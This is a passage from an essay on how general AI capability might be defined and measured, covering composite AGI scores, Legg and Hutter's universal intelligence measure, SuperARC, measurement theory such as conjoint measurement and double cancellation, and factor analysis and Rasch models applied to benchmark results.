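Even with the list and the weights settled, someone has to choose how to combine the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for total failure in another. The objection is fair, especially since Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part. One stricter option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averages over a range of means, from the ordinary one to others even stricter than the geometric mean. This reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (the figure Fourati quotes) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

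But these figures depend on arbitrary choices too. Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16%. Keeping the zero for memory storage would make it 0%, and a smaller replacement would put it somewhere in between. Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, where versions of the model got about 10% and 18%. That is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated tests can be close without measuring the same thing.

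### Test conditions and the ceiling

A definition by tests also has to say what help a model may use. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a model using one strength to cover for a weakness, such as searching the web because it can't reliably recall facts. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* asks why step-by-step written reasoning doesn't also count as a contortion, since the model is using its writing to make up for weak logic. It is hard to see a principled reason to treat the two differently. The post adds that some future AGIs might consist of several separable parts, and would fail if testers switched some of them off.

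These conditions can change a score a lot. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Finally, the AGI score has a ceiling, like the MATH score. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves famous conjectures would get the same ten points. The ceiling is deliberate, since Hendrycks and colleagues want to define human-level AI and treat superintelligence as a separate concept. But because of it, the score can't represent a quantity with no upper limit.

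Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index when models approach the maximum score. Version 4.0 dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. If the index defined intelligence, a new version could make a model less intelligent without any change to the model.

### Every possible task at once

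Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, avoid choosing a list by including every task that a computer can simulate. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be anything from noughts and crosses to a whole simulated world. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, and the two go on taking turns. The agent's intelligence is then

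Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The Σ means adding up over all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
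- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a particular computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Simple environments therefore get the most weight. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. When someone taking an intelligence test has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests reward people for preferring simple patterns, and the weights reward agents for the same preference.

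The formula ranks some easy cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher than an agent that acts at random. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run.

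Under this definition, every value between the lowest and highest scores is some possible agent's score, so there are none of the gaps that a finite battery has. This is because an agent could flip a biased coin at the start to choose between two strategies, and its score would be the average of the two strategies' scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

### Why the total is finite and nobody can calculate it

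Υ adds up infinitely many weighted rewards, but it is finite because the weights add up to at most 1. If someone writes a program one bit at a time by flipping a fair coin, the chance of writing a particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024, which is exactly the weight of an environment whose shortest program is that one. The reference machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of any other program, so the flips can complete at most one program, and these chances can't add up to more than 1. Each reward is also at most 1, so Υ can't exceed 1.

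So Υ has an upper limit too, but a less serious one than 100% on a test, because AIXI has the top score and real agents should always have room above them. Counting how many times an agent has halved its distance from AIXI's score would even turn Υ into a scale with no upper limit.

The more serious problem is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to find the first environment with a complexity above a million bits and then simulate that environment. But that short program would describe the environment in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a program that simulates an environment sets an upper limit on the environment's complexity, but there is no general way to show that a shorter program doesn't exist. Legg and Hutter accept that this makes their measure impossible to apply directly. They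 suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that also counts a program's running time.

### Why some weighting is unavoidable

When there are infinitely many tasks, they cannot all count equally, although that would be simpler. The weights must add up to 1, but if every task has the same positive weight, however small, the total is infinite, and if every task has a weight of zero, the total is zero.

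If we instead list the tasks and measure the share an agent solves as the list gets longer, the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose an agent solves only the even-numbered tasks. If we list the tasks as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, its score approaches 50%. If we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd-numbered tasks before each even-numbered one, every task still appears exactly once, but the score approaches 33%.

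So the weights have to be unequal, which makes an index of all possible tasks close to an index of a finite list, though nobody can say exactly which tasks are on it. If the weights of infinitely many tasks add up to a finite total, some finite set of tasks must carry at least 99% of it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes Legg and Hutter's measure on these grounds, arguing that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

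The reference machine decides which tasks those are. Switching machines changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment is. If that number is 1,000, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, though theorists often treat such constants as harmless. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of machine makes AIXI score as close to the minimum as you like. They also proved that, for any strategy a computer can carry out, there is a machine that makes it score as close to the maximum as you like.

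A simplified machine shows how such a result is possible. Let the one-bit program "0" stand for an environment that gives the full reward of 1 if the agent's first move is "left" and nothing otherwise. Every other program is a thousand 1s followed by a program for the old machine. The new machine can still simulate everything the old one could, but half a point of the score depends on the first move in that one environment, and all other environments together add at most 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. A program that always outputs "left" therefore counts as almost maximally intelligent, while any agent that starts with "right" scores almost nothing.

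Nobody would choose this machine. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that the machine can affect the ranking, and suggested allowing only simple ones. They expected a switch between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That may be right, but someone would still have to decide which machines are simple or natural enough, and Leike and Hutter describe the choice as a long-standing open question. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes probably the most honest approach, which is to include the weights in the definition, so that an agent has a certain intelligence only relative to stated weights. A composite index also measures capability only relative to its weights.

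### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, tried to build a practical test from the same theory. Models see a short sequence of digits and must write a formula or program that reproduces it. They reason that a model has understood a sequence if it can generate it from something simpler. Testers can keep producing more complex sequences, so the test is meant to be open-ended and hard to prepare for.

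The scoring depends heavily on how a model gets its answer. A correct program that captures a real pattern counts in full, one that merely lists the positions of the 1s counts for a tenth, and one that just prints the sequence counts for a hundredth. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of sequences that the model answers in these three ways, and each δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well those answers compress the sequences.

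On 100 sequences of 0s and 1s, GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, with 0.042 out of 1. It reproduced every sequence, but always by listing positions. The researchers' own method, which estimates complexity by running huge numbers of tiny programs, scored 1.000. The paper says this is by design, and the score also uses that method to measure compression, so the result is weak evidence of which system is more capable. The language models tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, are also well out of date.

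The weights again determine the ranking. Claude 3.5 got 80% of the sequences wrong and scored 0.033, while Gemini reproduced all of them by printing and scored 0.008. If only correctness counted, Gemini would score 1.00 and Claude 3.5 would score 0.20. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues penalise printing because it doesn't show that a model has found a pattern. But a short sequence may have no pattern, and then printing it is about the best anyone can do. The models also did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to memorised formulas. Their recommendation to use only 0s and 1s may be right, but it is also a choice about which tasks count.

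The test does little to define an unbounded quantity. There are endlessly many sequences to draw on, but each published score comes from a finite set of them and can't exceed 1.

### Judging the definitions by Carnap's standards

Since these definitions are stipulations, it makes little sense to ask whether they are true. Carnap held that a more exact replacement for a vague everyday concept can only be more or less satisfactory, so *On the universal definition of intelligence* asks instead how satisfactory a definition is. Carnap's four criteria are similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, for example, they gave up part of the everyday meaning and got a more useful concept.

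On similarity, the AGI score does well when people want to compare a model with an educated adult, but badly once models go beyond that level. Legg and Hutter's measure covers everything from trivial programs to superhuman agents, and it doesn't count Deep Blue as generally intelligent, which matches most people's judgment. But it gives the most weight to the simplest environments, and few people who ask about a model's general capability mainly want to know how it does in those.

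No single concept may be able to replace "general intelligence", either. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares the AGI score with two other approaches, one based on levels of performance and one on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and concludes, "They are three quantities." The paper also considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks, and finds that only definitions based on task performance support it. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so others might disagree about particular verdicts, but the example shows that whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition even when everyone accepts the same test results.

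Legg and Hutter's formula is much simpler than the AGI score, which covers ten domains and dozens of narrower abilities. The formula is also more exact once a reference machine is specified, since some of the AGI score's marks depend on a grader's judgement. But the AGI score is more practical, because graders can use it to give GPT-5 a rough mark, whereas nobody can calculate GPT-5's Υ.

Fruitfulness is the hardest criterion to meet, because nobody can stipulate it. For Carnap, a fruitful concept helps scientists state many general laws, or theorems if it belongs to logic or mathematics. Legg and Hutter's measure has led to some theorems, including that AIXI gets the top score and Leike and Hutter's proof of how little that score means. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* doubts that it will yield interesting theorems that don't depend on arbitrary choices in the definition. And because nobody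 can measure Υ, no experiment can relate it to anything else. The AGI score at least shows developers where a model is weak, such as in storing new memories. It could in principle appear in empirical laws, such as one describing how capability grows with computing power, but only two models have official scores, which isn't yet enough data to find such a law.

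## When an ordering of models becomes a quantity

Each of these definitions gives general capability a number, but that doesn't show that capability comes in amounts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* takes up Carnap's division of scientific concepts into classificatory, comparative and quantitative ones, such as "warm", "warmer" and "temperature". People who call one model more capable than another are using a comparative concept. To show that capability is also a quantity, they need further facts about how models behave, of the kind that representation theorems set out.

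A representation theorem lists conditions on what people can observe, such as which of two rods sticks out further. If the observations meet those conditions, there are numbers that match them. An accompanying uniqueness theorem states how much choice remains in picking the numbers.

The simplest case is a plain ordering. Suppose people can compare any two things in a finite collection, and if A is at least as great as B, and B is at least as great as C, then A is at least as great as C. It is then always possible to assign numbers that match the ordering, for example by giving each thing its rank, counting up from the bottom. But any other numbers in the same order fit equally well, so the scale is only ordinal.

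Researchers must set the rule that the numbers have to follow before they see the results. *Measurement problems of theory and application* points out that otherwise anyone can match a finite set of observations to numbers by picking an arbitrary relation between the numbers. For order, the rule is that the greater thing gets the greater number.

### Three models and eight tasks

Suppose three models take eight tasks. Model A passes tasks 1 and 2, Model B passes tasks 1 to 4, and Model C passes tasks 1 to 6. These sets are nested, since B passes everything A passes and C passes everything B passes. The results therefore clearly rank C above B and B above A.

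Their totals of 2, 4 and 6 put the models in order, but they don't show that B is twice as capable as A, or halfway between A and C. The numbers 1, 2 and 100 give the same order, and so do 1, 99 and 100. If the testers add two tasks that B and C can do but A can't, the totals become 2, 6 and 8. B's total is then three times A's and two-thirds of the way from A's to C's, though none of the models has changed.

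A nested table never shows how far apart the models are, no matter how many tasks the testers add. A new task may separate two models that were tied, or show more precisely which tasks a model can pass. But the table only places models and tasks in a single order, with each model above the tasks it passes and below the ones it fails. The distances could be larger in one part of that order and smaller in another without changing any of the results.

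Model D passes only tasks 1 and 7. Model A passes task 2, which D fails, and D passes task 7, which A fails, so the results alone don't rank either model above the other. The same is true of D compared with B or C. Ranking D against the others requires weighting the tasks, as in a composite index. D ties with A if every task is worth one point, but ranks first if task 7 is worth ten.

The test may be too coarse to tell D apart from the other three models. This is more promising than calling D level with them, which would make A and C level with each other even though C is clearly ahead. Similarly, a listener may be unable to distinguish the middle of three sounds from either of the others, yet clearly hear that the highest is higher than the lowest. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce called orderings of this kind semiorders. In *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*,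 Scott and Suppes (1958) proved that the items in any finite semiorder can be assigned numbers so that one item is noticeably greater than another exactly when its number is more than 1 higher.

D doesn't fit this pattern either. B's number would have to be more than 1 above A's, and C's more than 1 above B's, so C's would be more than 2 above A's. No number for D could be within 1 of both A's and C's. A coarse test of a single ability therefore can't explain these results, and it is more natural to think that D has a different mix of abilities.

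### What joining adds for length

Rods have more structure than this because people can lay them end to end. The mathematician Otto Hölder set out conditions for measuring such quantities in 1901. For rods, they are roughly these:

- The order condition holds: anyone can compare two rods, and the comparisons never go round in a circle.
- The order and grouping in which someone joins rods make no difference to the result.
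- Adding equal rods to two others doesn't change which is longer.
- Two joined rods are longer than either alone.
- If one rod is longer than another, some third rod makes up the difference.
- Enough copies of any rod, however short, will exceed any other rod. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean condition.

If all of this is true, we can assign numbers to the rods so that the number for two joined rods is the sum of their separate numbers, and the only free choice is the unit. "Twice as long" then has a meaning that people can check, as it did with Hempel's metre bar.

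These conditions are facts about rods, and the corresponding statements about other things can be false. A litre of alcohol has the same volume as a litre of water, but if you add another litre of water to each, the alcohol mixture ends up with less volume. Some of the conditions are also easier to refute than others. Three rods would refute the order condition if the first were longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. No finite test can refute the Archimedean condition, because if a million copies of a short rod laid end to end don't reach the end of a long one, a few more might.

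In the 1930s, the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to consider whether psychologists could measure anything scientifically. The physicist Norman Campbell, an influential member, thought they couldn't, because nobody can join two sensations or two abilities. The same objection applies to joining copies of an AI model.

### Equal steps without joining

In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require joining objects together. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, needs only an ordering of outcomes that two factors produce together. The economist Gérard Debreu had published a closely related result in 1960. In *Measurement*, Narens and Luce (1986) give momentum as an example, with mass and velocity as the factors. A heavy ball rolling slowly can have the same momentum as a light ball rolling fast. Similarly, a better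 model may do as well on a hard task as a worse model does on an easy one.

Here are some invented success rates, each from many runs of one model on one task:

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Middle model | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Weak model | 55% | 35% | 20% |

The table meets one condition of the theory, called independence or single cancellation, because the models come in the same order on every task and the tasks come in the same order for every model. This is enough to rank the models and tasks, but not to measure them.

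The more demanding condition is double cancellation. Suppose each model has some amount of ability and each task some amount of easiness, and a higher sum of the two always means a higher success rate. The strong model does better on the medium task than the middle model does on the easy one (80% against 75%), so

strong + medium > middle + easy

The middle model does better on the hard task than the weak model does on the medium one (40% against 35%), so

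middle + hard > weak + medium

Adding these together and cancelling "middle" and "medium", which are on both sides, gives

strong + hard > weak + easy

But the strong model gets 50% on the hard task, which is less than the 55% the weak model gets on the easy one. So no amounts of ability and easiness can produce this table. Rescaling the percentages wouldn't help, because the argument depends only on their order.

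If the strong model got 58% on the hard task, the contradiction would disappear. Abilities of 0, 4 and 6.5 for the models and easiness values of 0, 3 and 5 for the hard, medium and easy tasks would then put all nine results in the right order.

With that change, the table also contains information about the gaps between models. The middle model scores higher on the hard task than the weak model does on the medium task, so going from the weak model to the middle one raises the score more than going from the hard task to the medium one. The middle model also scores higher on the medium task (60%) than the strong model does on the hard task (58%), so going from the middle model to the strong one raises the score less than that same change of task. The gap between the weak and middle models is therefore larger than the gap between the middle and strong models, a comparison that the nested example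 did not allow.

The same method can also produce equal units. A tester could look for a series of models in which each one does exactly as well on the hard task as the one before did on the medium task. Each step makes up for the same change of task, so the models are evenly spaced, like the marks on a ruler. This only works if there are enough suitable models and tasks, and an Archimedean condition must hold here too. Double cancellation ensures that another pair of tasks won't give conflicting spacing.

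*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that double cancellation doesn't follow from a list of other conditions that includes a consistent order, the existence of suitable cases and the Archimedean condition. So even with an endless supply of models and tasks, a ranking of models that meets those conditions doesn't show that capability has equal units.

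If all the conditions hold, the result is an interval scale, on which "halfway between A and C" is meaningful but "twice as capable as A" is not. Even "halfway" depends on the convention that ability and easiness are added. If every ability and easiness value x were replaced with 10^x, abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would become 1, 10 and 100, and the middle model would no longer be halfway. Multiplying the two factors would then fit the same results. Physicists have a similar choice with length, and they use addition because it is much more convenient.

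### What more tasks can narrow

A finite table can support a scale without determining it. In the version of the table with 58%, the gap between the weak and middle models is larger than the gap between the middle and strong models, but it could be slightly larger or a thousand times larger. More tasks can narrow this range. Suppose a tester adds two tasks, P and Q:

| | Hard | P | Medium | Q | Easy |
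|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 58% | 73% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Middle model | 40% | 57% | 60% | 71% | 75% |
| Weak model | 20% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 55% |

The strong model scores higher on the hard task than the middle model does on P (58% against 57%), so the difference in difficulty between the hard task and P is smaller than the gap between those two models. The difference in difficulty between P and Q is also smaller than that gap, because the strong model on P beats the middle model on Q (73% against 71%). But these two differences add up to more than the gap between the weak and middle models, because the weak model on Q beats the middle model on the hard task (45% against 40%). The gap between the weak and middle models is therefore less than twice the gap between the middle and strong models.

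Further tasks could narrow the range, but inequalities like these never reduce it to a single value. Fixing a single value requires exact ties, such as two models with the same chance of success on two different tasks, and a finite number of runs can't establish an exact tie. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons fixes an additive scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

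Adding tasks can't repair a violation either, because three models and three tasks that really break double cancellation will still break it in the larger set. Testers can drop the tasks that cause the violation, but then the scale covers only the tasks that remain.

Scott and Suppes studied a related kind of data, in which people compare differences directly. For example, a listener might judge whether two sounds differ more in loudness than two others do. If the collection of sounds is infinite and rich enough, any two sets of numbers that fit the judgments differ only in their zero and unit. Scott and Suppes called the situation for finite collections "quite hopeless", because two sets of numbers can both fit the judgments without any such simple relation between them.

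They also showed that checking only some of the models at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose ten models are ranked by capability, and experts compare the gaps between them. The experts match each of the four steps from the first model to the fifth with a different step between the sixth and the tenth, and judge the steps in each pair equal. But they also judge the distance from the first model to the fifth to be smaller than the distance from the sixth to the tenth. No numbers can fit those judgments, because equal steps must add up to equal distances. Yet the experts' other judgments can be such that, if any one model is removed, some set of numbers fits all the judgments about the remaining nine.

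Scott and Suppes proved that, however many items a tester checks at a time, there is a larger collection whose differences fail the test as a whole even though every group of that size passes. Plain orderings are easier to test, since checking every three items is enough. A computer can still check a particular table of differences as a whole by searching for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities at once. But real results contain errors, so an exact solution seldom exists, and the tester has to decide how many failures to attribute to chance.

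### Michell's charge against psychology

Psychologists had been reporting amounts of intelligence for decades before Luce and Tukey published their theory, and most carried on without using it. Michell (2008) argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that psychologists had accepted that psychological attributes are quantities without seriously testing this, and had hardly noticed that it was a hypothesis. He calls a science pathological when its mainstream does this. The same criticism applies equally to AI developers who publish one number for capability and compare the gaps between models.

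Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) had answered an earlier version of the charge in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They accepted that the earlier charge was relevant to classical test theory, which works with total scores, but argued that it was largely irrelevant to item response models, which estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. This difference looks very much like the sum of ability and easiness in conjoint measurement.

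Perline, Wright and Wainer argued in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979) that the Rasch model is conjoint measurement with chance built in. One of their examples used nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people released from prison, such as whether they had a history of drug use. The supposed ability was staying out of trouble on parole. They grouped people by total score and scaled the results once with the Rasch model and once with a program that looks for the rescaling of the percentages that comes closest to a sum. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.997.

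This is weak evidence that the data are additive, because both methods fit an additive scale whether or not one exists. The percentages violate the independence condition. Among people with a total score of two, 51% had the favourable answer on car theft and 21% had it on age at first commitment. Among people with a score of five, the figures were 68% and 84%, so their order reversed. Perline and colleagues also tested whether each item's difficulty stayed the same at different score levels, and rejected this for six of the nine items. They acknowledged these as serious signs of instability, even though the data seemed to fit the model well overall.

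The psychometrician Andrew Kyngdon objected to the comparison. In a representation theorem, numbers stand for observed relations between real things, and Kyngdon argued that the Rasch model doesn't start from a genuine set of such relations. In *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten conceded that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce conjoint measurement, but maintained that it could in principle. Michell's position is fairly close to theirs, accepting in a passage quoted in *Validity and assessment* that conjoint measurement can apply to Rasch's model if the model is true.

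The disagreement is largely about what it takes to show that the model is true. Borsboom and Mellenbergh seem right that item response models can be tested, since a Rasch model makes predictions about a table of results and those predictions can fail. But Michell's complaint still matters, because someone who looked only at the overall fit and the correlation in the parole data would have missed the failure.

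### Testing the conditions on AI models

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AI and proposes starting from the relation "at least as capable as" and asking which conditions it meets. Perrier lists leaderboard ranks as ordinal and calls an interval scale of capability "hypothetical". The paper also asks whether the ordering breaks down when one model beats another on some tasks but not others, as with Model D, and allows that a single scale for capability might not exist. It sets out a programme for future research and doesn't test the conditions on any results.

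*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes building scales for AI from reference points that people already know, much as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. This would help because a human baseline on one benchmark becomes useless when a harder benchmark replaces it. However, two reference points fix only a zero and a unit, so the scale would still need evidence that a step near the bottom equals a step near the top.

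Nobody seems to have published a test of double cancellation on benchmark results. The closest thing to a direct test is *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which studies models' preferences rather than their capabilities. It uses the probabilities a model assigns to different answers to check its choices against standard conditions from economics, including transitivity.

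Such a test should be easier to run on AI models than on people. Perline and colleagues noted that a person can't be asked the same question repeatedly and give independent answers, so they had to group people by total score. A language model can start afresh each time, so testers can estimate its chance of success on a single task directly. Telling a 50% chance from a 55% chance with reasonable confidence takes roughly 800 runs of each. Testers would also need tasks that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because if one model always passes a task and another always fails it, the result only ranks them, as in the nested example.

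A table of very different tasks would probably fail the independence condition, before double cancellation was even tested. If one model is better at coding and another is better at medicine, their order changes between those tasks. A table of tasks that test a narrower ability, such as adding numbers of different lengths, is more likely to pass.

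## What tables of benchmark scores show about a single underlying ability

Analysts usually ask whether a single number for each model could roughly reproduce a whole table of scores, rather than testing for an additive scale. That number is the value of a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that analysts include in a statistical model to explain patterns in scores.

The idea of a single underlying ability is attractive because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists saw the same pattern in people's test scores, which led them to the "common factor" Boring described.

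### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation. In the simplest version, one common factor contributes to every score:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The scores and the factor are in standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. The remainder is the part of a score specific to one test, including luck. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

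Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for a maths test, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading. Maths and coding then correlate at 0.72, maths and reading at 0.63, and coding and reading at 0.56. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores associated with the factor, which is 81% for maths and 49% for reading.

An analyst sees only the correlations and has to work out the loadings from them. Here the maths loading is the square root of 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56, or 0.9. With only three tests, an analyst can usually find loadings that fit perfectly, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If a trivia test has a loading of 0.6, it must correlate with the other three at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. If trivia and reading correlate at 0.8 instead, one factor isn't enough, and the analyst may add another that affects only those two tests.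 Like the two reduction sentences about long division, the one-factor model therefore implies something about test results alone, and the results can contradict it.

When an analysis uses more than one factor, the analyst can often describe the same correlations equally well with one large factor and one small one or with two of medium size. Similarly, people can describe the same position on a map using north and east or using two diagonal directions. The size of the largest factor is therefore partly the analyst's choice.

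### What the studies of language models found

The early studies had small or unusual samples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) summarises two of them. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had scores for 29 language models and settled on three factors, the largest of which accounted for 33% of the variation that the tests shared. The fit was poor by the usual standards of social science. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and tried to sort the tests into abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which also underlies Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. They couldn't get an acceptable fit that way, but they did with a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variation in the results, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

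Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly measured a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, or adjustable values. The thesis uses a much larger sample of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, scored on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

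Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities" model, which instead lets size influence several separate capabilities and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, levelling off near the top and bottom. The dominant factor disappeared, with the three largest factors now accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concluded that the general factor was illusory.

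The thesis's own results only weakly support this conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Directly removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The structured model predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than an older method did for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance.

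If making a model larger improves it at nearly everything, size is a cause of general capability rather than a rival explanation. An analyst who removes the effect of size then also removes some of the capability. Similarly, age predicts children's height very well, but height and age are different things.

### Structure and prediction can disagree

Companies often don't publish the size of their best models, so Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used release date instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026 and covered twelve benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Each of the table's 421 rows was a model with a particular reasoning setting. Only 96 had all twelve scores, and the main results depend on those.

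The standard rules for choosing the number of factors all gave one, but Zhu extracted three because a single factor would have accounted for 100% of the shared variation by definition. The largest of the three accounted for 74.5%, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the change ran from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

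Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. An average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors accounted for 81%. That gain is small but larger than chance would easily explain, and the eight other benchmarks showed a similar gain. However, the three factors did better only with linear prediction methods, while the average did better with methods built from decision trees, which fitted these data less well.

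Zhu presents this as a disagreement between two tests of construct validity. The tests can disagree because they differ in how large a further factor must be to affect the result. With 96 rows, an analyst can distinguish a further factor from noise only if it is fairly large, but a much smaller one can still improve predictions slightly. Models can therefore differ in more than one way even when a factor analysis finds only one factor. A single average is good enough for a rough ranking, but a company choosing a model for one kind of work has reason to look at the separate scores.

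### What else could produce one strong factor

A strong first factor shows that the models in the sample differ mostly along one line, so a model's position on that line predicts many of its scores. This finding is useful and wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that each model has a single ability that it uses on every task.

Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all correlate, because older children have more of each. A factor analysis would find one strong factor, even though large feet and a large vocabulary don't come from the same ability. Newer AI models are also better than older ones at many things, partly because developers work on many things at once. Among models released in the same month, the common factor in benchmark scores might be much weaker.

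A general factor can also appear because tests draw on overlapping sets of skills, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose models have 100 small, unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws equally on a random 80 of them. Any two benchmarks then share about 64 skills, and their scores correlate at about 0.8. A factor analysis would find one factor that explains about 80% of the variation, although the models in this example have no general ability.

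Training data could have the same effect. If some developers train on more practice questions, or on leaked benchmark questions, their models' scores will rise on many tests together. The format of the tests could also make scores rise and fall together. All 19 tasks in Kearns's data were multiple choice, so a model that handles that format badly would lose marks on every one. Correlations alone can't separate these explanations. Training a model on one kind of task and checking which other scores improve would help more.

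### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Factor analysis usually deals with total scores. Item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, deals with single items instead. The Rasch formula for the chance of a right answer is

P = e^(θ−b) / (1 + e^(θ−b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. This table gives the chances for three items:

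| Ability | Easy item (b = −1) | Medium item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 1) | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 1.5 |
| θ = 0.8 | 86% | 69% | 45% | 2.0 |
| θ = 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 2.6 |
| θ = 4 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 2.9 |

An analyst estimates a model's ability by finding the θ that makes its results most probable. In the Rasch model, this is the θ whose expected number of right answers equals the actual number. A model that gets any two of these items right therefore has an estimated ability of 0.8. A model that solves the two hardest items and misses the easy one gets the same estimate as one that solves the two easiest, so under this formula, an unusual pattern like Model D's doesn't change the estimate for a given number of right answers.

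If a model gets all three items right, its estimated ability is infinite. An ability of 4 fits that result better than an ability of 2, and 10 fits better still, because the expected number right keeps rising toward three without reaching it. Similarly, a model that gets nothing right has an estimate of minus infinity. Analysts avoid this by adding harder or easier items, or by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely. If they make that assumption, the estimate for a model with a perfect score depends heavily on it.

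The zero of the scale is a convention. If we add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences stay the same, and so do the predictions. The unit is a convention too. If we multiplied every ability and difficulty by ten and divided their difference by ten in the formula, the predictions would stay the same.

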